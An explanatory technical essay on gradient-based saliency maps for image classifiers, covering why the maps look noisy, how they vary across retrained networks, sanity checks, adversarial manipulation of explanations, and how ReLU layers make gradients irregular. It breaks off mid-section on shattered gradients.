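# Noisy pixel attributions and counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

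## Image classifiers, gradients and pixel attributions

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "gazelle" or "soup bowl". Since about 2012 the strongest classifiers have been neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rules the network ends up with, and inspecting the weights does not reveal them. One family of methods for explaining the network's decisions, pixel attribution, gives each pixel a number for its part in the decision and displays the numbers as a heatmap. Another family alters the picture until the decision changes and presents the altered picture as a counterfactual explanation. Both rely on fairly simple mathematics, most of which concerns the gradient.

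### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is an array of numbers. In the usual format, described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), each pixel of a grey picture is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each pixel of a colour picture is three such numbers, for red, green and blue. An image's numbers, written one after another, form a list, x. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, x has 150,528 numbers.

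A classifier is a function that turns this list into one number per class. The number for class c is its class score, or logit, S_c(x), and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Most networks then apply the softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k).

The network computes this function through a chain of simple layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the array, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A suitable grid gives a large output wherever there is a vertical edge, for example. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the array. After several rounds of these operations, a few layers of weighted sums produce the class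 scores. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and process them as a sequence of tokens. Attribution methods have been extended to these models, as the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes.

### The gradient and the saliency map

If one number x_i in the picture changes by a tiny amount and the rest stay fixed, the class score S_c changes slightly. The partial derivative ∂S_c/∂x_i is the limit of the change in S_c divided by the change in x_i, as the change in x_i approaches zero. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each number in the picture.

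In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), raising one pixel's red value from 232 to 233 lowers the network's output for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. The derivative for that red value is therefore roughly minus 0.1 percentage points per step. Estimating every derivative this way for a 224 by 224 picture would take 150,529 runs of the network, one for the original and one for each changed colour value. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all the derivatives in one forward and one backward pass.

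The backward run applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer. A convolution passes the gradient back through the same grid of weights, flipped. Max-pooling sends it only to the position that held the largest value. A ReLU lets it through where the input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. In a ReLU example from Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, four units with inputs 1, 0, −1 and −10 receive gradients of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 from the layer above and pass down 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.

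Arranged in the shape of the picture, the gradient of a class score is a saliency map:

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) prefers the name "sensitivity map" for M_c(x) and interprets it as how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score for class c. The map also gives the best linear approximation to the network near x, so for a small change h to the picture, S_c(x + h) ≈ S_c(x) + M_c(x)·h. How small h has to be depends on the network, and for real networks it can be very small.

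One could differentiate the probability P_c instead of the score S_c. Lerma and Lucas (2023) note in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A pixel that raises every score equally can therefore have a large score gradient without affecting the decision, and two networks with identical probabilities can have quite different score-based saliency maps. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in most cases, though they acknowledge that the gradients of probabilities tend to vanish when the network is nearly certain.

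With two classes the relation is easy to write out:

∂P_1/∂x = P_1 · P_2 · (∂S_1/∂x − ∂S_2/∂x)

When the classifier is 99.9% certain, the factor in front is about a thousandth, which is why the gradient vanishes. But the factor is the same for every pixel, so it drops out when the software rescales the map for display. The rescaled map shows the difference between the two classes' saliency maps, and therefore what favours class 1 *over* class 2. Most saliency work nonetheless uses the class score.

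### Sensitivity and contribution

Attribution is the general word for a number given to each input feature as its share in, or its influence on, the output. "Share" and "influence" are different things, and a classifier small enough to check by hand is enough to separate them. Suppose a picture has three grey pixels, valued from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the score for some class is

S = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃

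For the picture (0, 0.2, 0.9) the score is 0 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3.

| Pixel | Value | Sensitivity (weight) | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The gradient of a linear function is its weights, so the saliency map is (4, −3, 1) for every picture. Pixel 1 ranks first, since brightening it by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.4. But pixel 1 is black in this picture, so it adds nothing to the score. Ranking the pixels by the size of their contributions gives the opposite order.

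Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with money. An investor's capital in ten years is 1.05 times the sum in one fund plus 10 times the sum in another. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the multipliers and choose the second fund. But if the investor started with $100,000 in the first fund and $1,000 in the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first. Ancona and colleagues think people usually want an explanation to give these contributions rather than the multipliers. Mucsányi and colleagues lean towards the multipliers, or weights, because a feature with value zero contributes zero but can still be important. They consider the weight the better measure of importance as long as the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale.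 Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so photographs don't meet the first of these conditions.

Contributions also have a weakness, because they depend on what counts as zero. Suppose we recode the three pixels so that white is 0 and black is 1. The picture becomes (1, 0.8, 0.1), the weights flip sign, and we add a constant of 2 to the formula to keep every score the same. The contributions are now −4, 2.4 and −0.1. Pixel 1 has gone from irrelevant to dominant, although neither the picture nor the classifier has changed in any way that matters. The sizes of the sensitivities have not changed. A contribution is always relative to some reference picture, and multiplying by pixel values implicitly uses whichever picture the file format codes as all zeros.

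In a network the weights are not fixed, and the two notions differ even more. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the example f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output and both derivatives are 1. Multiplying each derivative by its feature gives two "contributions" of 1, which add up to 2, twice the output they are meant to divide. The integrated gradients method corrects the sum by adding up gradients along a line from a reference picture to the actual one.

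### The first gradient maps

Researchers were using gradients to explain individual decisions before the deep-learning boom. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) wanted a procedure that would work for any classifier. By their account, only decision trees could explain individual decisions at the time. Their "explanation vector" is the gradient of a class probability at the input being explained. If a classifier outputs only labels, they fit a smooth classifier that imitates it and compute the gradient of the imitation.

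In one test, Baehrens and colleagues used 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits and a support vector machine (a standard classifier of the period) that told twos from eights. The imitating classifier disagreed with it on only 2% of the test digits. They then moved each digit step by step along its explanation vector. Several twos gained the missing strokes and turned into eights. Some eights never became twos, probably, they suggest, because those eights lay deep inside the cluster of other eights. They also recognized the method's main limitation, which is that the vector gives no information where the gradient is zero, as it is at a peak in the probability and throughout any region where the probability is flat.

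The paper's more persuasive evidence comes from chemistry, where the gradients could be checked against outside knowledge. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which compounds cause mutations and averaged its gradients over 4,512 test compounds. The average gradients were positive for nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic, and negative for all five known to be detoxifying. But the classifier's inputs were counts of 142 meaningful substructures, and a single pixel has no comparable meaning by itself.

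Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended gradient attribution to deep networks and photographs. Their network was trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. To rank an image's pixels by their influence on the class score, they reasoned from the linear case. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. Near any given image, a network is roughly a weighted sum, with the gradient supplying the weights. They also expected the pixels where a small change affects the score most to lie on the object.

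To test that expectation, Simonyan and colleagues entered an object localisation competition. Their program took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's, then used a standard segmentation algorithm to divide the rest of the picture between the two. The resulting bounding boxes were wrong for 46.4% of the test images. The winning entry was wrong for 29.9%, but it had been trained on object locations, while theirs used only class labels. Their entry from the year before, which was also trained on locations, was wrong for 50.0%.

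So gradients carry information about where the object is. The result gives weaker support for reading the map pixel by pixel, because the segmentation step needs only a rough cluster of high values and fills in the rest from colour. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged each map over ten crops and reflections of the image. The map for a single photograph can highlight areas outside the object. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar's chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a dog that a later network classed as a greyhound with 35% probability. The gradient map highlights the dog but also some areas around a nearby book.

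### From numbers to a picture

A gradient is a list of positive and negative numbers, three per pixel, and there is no single right way to draw it. Seemingly minor choices about how to draw it can change which parts of the image stand out.

**Sign.** The sign of a derivative shows whether the score would rise if the value increased (positive) or decreased (negative). Simonyan and colleagues used only the absolute value. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest this is because a ball has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. But they consider the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value maps out of their comparison because such maps make evidence against the class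 look the same as evidence for it. *A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes drawing two maps, one for each sign, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) displays its maps both ways.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attributions on networks with a planted trigger, a pattern that controls the output, so the testers know in advance which pixels matter. Signed and absolute scores highlighted noticeably different regions. All three gradient-based methods tested did better with absolute values, on traffic signs, small pictures and ImageNet.

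**Colour.** Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, but the map shows only one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, while Smilkov and colleagues' procedure sums the absolute values. A pixel with derivatives 3, 3 and 3 scores 3 by the first rule and 9 by the second. One with 5, 0 and 0 scores 5 by both, so the two rules rank these pixels in opposite orders.

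A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If a typical value is 1 and a handful reach 100, simple rescaling draws the typical pixel at 1% of full brightness, which looks black on a screen. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile before rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. With a cap of 5, the typical pixel appears at 20% of full brightness, which makes the faint scatter across the image visible. The top 1% of pixels, about 500 in a 224 by 224 image, all look equally bright. Each map is scaled separately, so brightness can't be compared between maps.

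Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so that the map shows how much each pixel contributes to the output rather than how sensitive the output is to it. The resulting maps are sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the picture produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. And if black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) goes further and rejects the multiplication as an artificial enhancement. That seems too strong as a general verdict, since there are legitimate reasons to want contributions, but it is a fair warning against judging maps by their looks.

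### Two questions

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers still do not agree on what a saliency map is for. In their example, a highlight on the fur may help explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat". A broader distinction is between two questions a person might have about a decision.

*Which pixels mattered?* Here the picture and the decision stay fixed, and the person wants the pixels ranked, or the score divided among them.

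A person who asks what would have had to be different wants a second picture, close to the first, that the classifier would have put in another class.

The gradient is related to both pixel attributions and counterfactual explanations. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a saliency map as the answer to a counterfactual question about an infinitesimal change to one pixel at a time. They doubt that anyone has ever wanted to know why a network decided as it did rather than as it would have for an invisibly different picture. Baehrens and colleagues followed the same kind of vector for several visible steps and arrived at an image of an eight.

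## What "noise" in a saliency map means

The saliency map of an ordinary classifier is usually a cloud of bright specks, some on the object and many off it. Researchers call such maps noisy, but they use the word for at least four different faults:

- Scatter: the bright pixels look as if someone had strewn them at random.
- Unfaithfulness: the scores don't match the model's behaviour. Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches what the model actually responds to, as opposed to what looks right to a person.
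- Instability: a change to the picture that nobody can see produces a very different map.
- Retraining variation: a second copy of the network, trained in the same way from a different random start, produces a different map for the same picture.

Scatter is visible in the map, but detecting the other three faults takes an experiment, and a map can have one fault without the others. Consider a linear classifier with random weights. Its gradient is its weights, so its map is white noise, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out. Yet the map describes the classifier exactly, and it is stable, since a linear classifier has the same map for every picture. An edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines, draws the object cleanly but doesn't use the classifier at all, so its drawing is the same for every retrained copy of the classifier.

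### Is the scatter a true description of the network?

Smilkov and colleagues considered the possibility that the scatter is accurate, and that networks base their decisions on pixels scattered across the picture. It is accurate in a narrow sense, because backpropagation computes the derivatives exactly, apart from rounding. A bright speck in the sky therefore means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the class score. But this sensitivity may have nothing to do with the decision.

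Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether irrelevant features contribute to the noise. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They replaced the top-left 10 by 10 pixels of every training picture with random values and trained a small convolutional network on the altered pictures. It reached 73.1% accuracy on test pictures, against 74.6% for the same network trained without the patch. The random values carried no information about a picture's class, yet the gradients in the patch were consistently nonzero. Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful", though they add that irrelevant features may not cause all of the noise.

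They attribute the noise to networks not filtering out irrelevant features in the forward pass. A pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if, in every layer, at least one ReLU unit connected to it has a positive input and so passes its signal on. To see whether irrelevant signals get through, they outlined the object in 100 correctly classified pictures and switched off the network's units over either the object or the background. Switching off the object units reduced the winning class's lead much more. But both kinds of unit seemed to be active about equally often, though they judged this by eye and left the measurement to others. They also observed that small background gradients in the upper layers grew as backpropagation multiplied them layer after layer.

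The paper's proposed remedy, Rectified Gradient, changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient R through a ReLU unit if the unit's activation a is positive. Rectified Gradient lets it through only if the product a · R exceeds a threshold τ, which is set separately for each layer. In the paper's example, four units have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and receive gradients of 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. Ordinary backpropagation passes the first three gradients. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so a threshold between 3 and 20 passes only the gradient of 10. At the input, the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values and drops negative results.

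The resulting maps are much cleaner and put little weight on the random patch. Kim and colleagues also report better results than the plain gradient when they deleted pixels and retrained the network. But the user has to choose what percentage of units to block in each layer. On a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, blocking 80% to 90% left the butterfly and nearby flowers or grass, while blocking more than 95% left mainly the spots on its wings. The flowers may well help the network identify the butterfly, and the method doesn't determine whether they count as noise.

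The patch test itself also has a problem. It shows that the map highlights uninformative pixels, but a network can respond to pixels that carry no information about the label, so the map may still be right about the model. Kim and colleagues used the same patch for all images. An unchanging patch adds a constant to the network's calculations, which the network can offset by adjusting its other weights, so training doesn't penalize sensitivity to changes in that corner. The first-layer filters slide over the whole picture, so a filter that detects edges elsewhere will detect them in the corner too. If someone altered the patch after training, the scores would probably change, and in that case the nonzero gradient would correctly describe the network.

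Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, designed a sharper test using pictures made of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Their networks classified 99.99% of test pictures correctly, and blanking the square pattern changed almost none of the predictions. The gradient maps still highlighted both blocks.

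Shah and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to look for a digit in both places, and that the gradient showed both. They call this feature leakage, because places that matter in other pictures show up in the map of this one. To test the idea, they made a second set of pictures with the digit always on top, and the maps of networks trained on these highlighted the digit and suppressed the square. They also proved a version of the effect for a simplified data set, in which the signal can appear in some positions but never in others. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large at every position that can hold the signal and zero at the rest.

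So the gradient marks every place where a digit *could* matter. This is accurate about sensitivity, but it misleads readers who think it shows which pixels decided this case. However, leakage doesn't fully explain the patch result, because no CIFAR-10 training image had any part of an object in the covered corner.

### Retrained copies of the same network

A saliency map may be accurate about one network and still be a poor guide to the data. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, had in mind the use of maps to learn about the data. A pathologist might train a classifier to predict how a tumour will respond to treatment, then use attributions to learn which tissue features matter. If two equally good versions of the classifier highlight different tissue, at least one of the maps is an incomplete account of the disease.

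They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of training pictures, and all reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each picture, Woerl and colleagues computed the average of the 30 gradient maps and the standard deviation at each pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the overall size of the average map divided by the overall size of the deviations:

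SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 0.59 for ResNet18 on Imagenette and 0.56 on CIFAR-10. With two other architectures included, the values ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, so the part of the maps that varied between copies was roughly twice the size of the part they shared. If each map is the average plus independent noise, the expected cosine similarity of two copies' maps (1 for identical maps) is about SNR² / (1 + SNR²), which is about 0.26 for a ratio of 0.59.

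More elaborate methods helped less than one might hope. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference image. LIME hides patches of the image and fits a simple linear model to the effects, and SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Grad-CAM weights the network's internal feature maps by their gradients and produces a coarser map. SmoothGrad averages maps over copies of the image with random noise added. The table gives the ratios for ResNet18.

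| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad (applied to integrated gradients) | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

SHAP had the lowest ratio, but Woerl and colleagues suggest that this may be because it is *more* specific to the features each copy uses. If two copies use different features, faithful maps of them should differ, so a low ratio does not necessarily count against a method.

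The variation comes from both the starting weights and the random order of training pictures, since giving every copy the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83. In smaller networks, the ratio fell with extra depth and rose with extra width. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it sharply, and nearly linear networks had by far the most consistent gradients.

Averaging the maps from n copies divides the noise by the square root of n, so 30 copies remove most of the variation and raise the ratio about 5.5-fold, from 0.59 to roughly 3.2. The average map suits the pathologist, who cares about the tissue, but is of little use to someone who has to explain one particular network's decision, because it describes none of the 30 networks exactly.

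Later results are less uniform. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten copies of each architecture to predict human ratings of how authentic an image looks. LIME maps from different copies had a correlation of about 0.85, and Grad-CAM maps also agreed well. By the rough conversion above, the LIME ratios for ResNet18 correspond to similarities of only about 0.4 to 0.5, so the choice of measure alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But the task is quite different, and variation from retraining may depend heavily on the task. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats the variation of maps across training runs as established, but the statistics it computes from those maps to compare how different models rank image regions were stable from run to run.

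### Clean maps that ignore the network

Some methods produce maps that are neither scattered nor variable, but for a bad reason. Guided backpropagation, for example, computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps are crisp, and the object is easy to recognise.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. An explanation of what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

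Gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same when the weights were randomised, and with shuffled labels they still put positive weight on most of a handwritten digit. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, but the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remained because the method multiplies by the pixel values, so the photograph itself appears in the map.

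A small calculation in the same paper shows how a picture's edges can appear in a map without any learning. The network in the calculation applies one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLU units are active. Pixels in a uniform area have the same pattern of active units and therefore the same gradient. The pattern changes along an edge, so the edge shows up whatever the filter's weights are.

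Two replies weaken the verdict on guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticize the tests for using pictures with one prominent object. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, the right map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may do the same. They built tasks in which only part of the picture matters, such as one that paired two small photographs, say an espresso and a baboon, and based the label only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained network but both objects with a random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test is demanding enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

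Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, go after the scoring. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero and the test records a large change. A method that simply output random specks would get a nearly perfect score. The plain gradient may owe some of its good result to its scatter.

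Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers on top can't restore it. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. When two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and one group's activations are ten times as strong, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger. When they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the drop in the prediction, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient. They would keep randomisation as a pass-or-fail check but stop using it to rank methods.

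Researchers still run the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer, whose maps changed substantially. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of a network barely changed the maps from a new attribution method, SplitLRP, by two measures (similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00), but by SSIM the similarity was only about 0.5. A method can therefore pass or fail depending on the measure, so I would read a pass as ruling out the edge-detector case and little else.

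### Changing the map and keeping the prediction

The easiest way to show instability is to change the picture very slightly. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and shifted every pixel value by 8, up or down at random, which is hard to see. The label stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. In a 224 by 224 picture, chance alone would give about 2%. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports similar behaviour on handwritten digits, where LIME's explanations changed most.

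Deliberate changes do more damage than random ones. Ghorbani and colleagues repeatedly adjusted a photograph of a truck in whichever direction moved the map most, and shifted its highlights to a cloud above the truck. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. Starting from a picture x, they searched for a nearby picture x′ that minimises

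‖h(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation method, g the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two aims. They gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a cat, and made another map display a sentence announcing the manipulation. The attack worked on all six methods they tried, including guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. No classification changed, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth.

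Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All the pictures that give exactly the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the output stays the same. Suppose a picture has only two pixels and its score depends only on its distance from some point, so that pictures with equal scores form circles. On a circle of radius 0.1, only pixel 1 has a nonzero derivative at the rightmost point, and only pixel 2 has one at the top. These two pictures are 0.14 apart and have the same score, but their maps highlight different pixels. On a circle of radius 10, a step of the same length would turn the gradient by less than one degree.

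Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, in a smooth network, the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest nearby curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of adjustable sharpness β, caps the curvature at a level proportional to β. When they computed maps this way with β around 1, they recovered the original explanation of a manipulated picture.

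Ghorbani and colleagues add that the number of pixels matters. For a small change δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear classifier has H = 0, so its map can't be moved. For a score of the form g(w·x), with g a curved function, each pixel's gradient changes by the fraction

(w·δ) g″ / g′

An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes w·δ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a colour photograph, that sum is about 388, so imperceptible changes to single pixels add up to a large effect. In this example, however, the attack scales every pixel's value in the map by the same factor, so the map gets brighter or dimmer as a whole and looks the same after rescaling. The surfaces of equal score are flat, so the gradient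 always points in the same direction. An attacker can rearrange the map only if these surfaces are curved, as they are in deep networks.

The gradient is still accurate. Ghorbani and colleagues state that the map correctly gives the network's sensitivity both before and after the change, and that the fragility is in the network, not the map. This is little help to someone relying on the explanation. A doctor who sees a highlighted region in a scan will assume that a practically identical scan would have the same region highlighted, and with these networks that assumption is unsafe.

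### Networks with cleaner gradients

These problems persist. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) lists noise, instability, limited faithfulness and vulnerability to manipulation as common failings of gradient-based maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it "uncertain" whether the noise reflects real features of the learned model or the limits of the attribution method.

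The best evidence on that question comes from changing the network while keeping the method the same. A robust model is a classifier trained so that small changes to the input hardly change its output, usually through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool it. Its plain gradient maps are much sparser than an ordinary classifier's. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers an explanation for very wide two-layer networks and very small alterations. In that setting, adversarial training favours classifiers whose gradients have a small sum of absolute values, and penalising that sum tends to push many of the values to zero. Sparser maps are not better in every respect. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, adversarial training made maps more stable under random noise, but some explanations were still brittle.

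Shah and colleagues also tested robust networks on their two-block pictures. These networks were as accurate as the ordinary ones, at 99.99%, but their gradients highlighted only the digit. Backpropagation worked the same way in both cases, so the stray highlights on the square must come from the ordinary networks themselves. At least in this example, the map was noisy because it correctly described an untidy network.

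## How a network's layers make its gradients irregular

Adversarial training makes a network's gradients less irregular by changing its weights, but the types of layers in the network also affect the gradients. ReLUs, strided convolutions and max-pooling each make the gradient irregular in a different way, and some of this irregularity is present before training.

### Flat pieces and sudden jumps

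A ReLU unit multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive (the unit is on) and by 0 if not (the unit is off). Now take one picture, note which units are on, and freeze them all in that state. Every layer has become a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With the units frozen, the class score is therefore

S(x) = w·x + b

and its gradient is w. A small change to the picture that switches no unit leaves w exactly as it was. If the change does switch a unit, that unit's weights enter or drop out of the calculation, and w jumps. The score itself doesn't jump, because a unit's output is zero at the moment it switches. A ReLU network is therefore *piecewise linear*: its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases, with a single gradient on each piece. Max-pooling fits the same description, since it is linear for as long as the same position holds the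 largest value.

Here is a network with two pixels and two hidden units, small enough to check by hand:

S = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Picture (x₁, x₂) | Units that are on | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50) | both | 0.01 | (1, −5) |
| (0.50, 0.49) | first | 0.03 | (3, −3) |
| (0.50, 0.51) | second | −0.02 | (−2, −2) |
| (0.49, 0.50) | neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

Between any two of these pictures, no pixel differs by more than about five steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the scores differ by at most 0.05. Yet the derivative for pixel 1 is 1, 3, −2 and 0 in the four pictures. In the first picture's saliency map, pixel 2 is five times as bright as pixel 1. The two pixels are equally bright in the next two maps, and the last map is blank.

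Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) note in *SmoothHess* that the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere. The gradient changes only at the creases between the network's linear regions, so how irregular it is near an ordinary image depends on how many creases lie close to that image.

Depth can multiply the jumps in a network's gradient. A layer of two units can compute t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If the output passes through a second copy of the layer, the result rises and falls twice. With ten copies, it rises and falls 512 times, on 1,024 linear pieces whose slopes alternate between +1,024 and −1,024. If x is a pixel's brightness, one step on the 0-to-255 scale crosses about four pieces. Training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with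 depth, and Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues point out in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) that the number of jumps in the gradient grows with it.

### One pixel's derivative along an invisible path

Smilkov and colleagues looked for such jumps in a trained classifier. They took a photograph x and gradually added a fixed sample of very faint random noise, ε, moving the picture along a straight line from x to x + ε. The pictures at the two ends look the same to a person, and the network classified every picture in between correctly. For one pixel, they plotted the derivatives of the class score with respect to its red, green and blue values, and all three swung sharply along the line. The plot shows each derivative as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient, so the swings are large relative to the values in the map.

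Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that much of the noise in saliency maps comes from such "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives. They present the plot, which covers one pixel of one photograph, as a plausibility argument. The reasoning also has a gap, because the plot shows the derivative at one pixel changing as the picture changes, whereas a map looks noisy because the derivative changes from one pixel to the next. The linear classifier with random weights, mentioned earlier, has a noisy map even though its derivatives do not change with the picture.

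Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that where neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs, sharp changes in a network's output show up as fine-grained variation across its gradient map. The proof relies on a mathematical approximation (kernel methods) whose fit to real networks is uncertain, so the experiment matters more. They trained convolutional networks that were identical except for the activation function, which ranged from ReLU to softplus curves of varying smoothness. The earlier work on manipulated explanations swapped in softplus only when computing the map, whereas here it was also used in training.

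They measured each map's graininess by splitting it into waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel, and averaging the waves' frequencies, weighted by power. On Imagenette this "expected frequency" was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for one with a smooth activation (the units are only useful for comparison). It rose as the activation became sharper on all four data sets, with ten training runs each. So the creases cause part of the graininess, at least in these fairly simple networks, which had no skip connections or batch normalisation.

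### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi and colleagues studied why very deep networks are hard to train, and their paper doesn't discuss saliency maps. They began with a toy network that takes one number and returns one number, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

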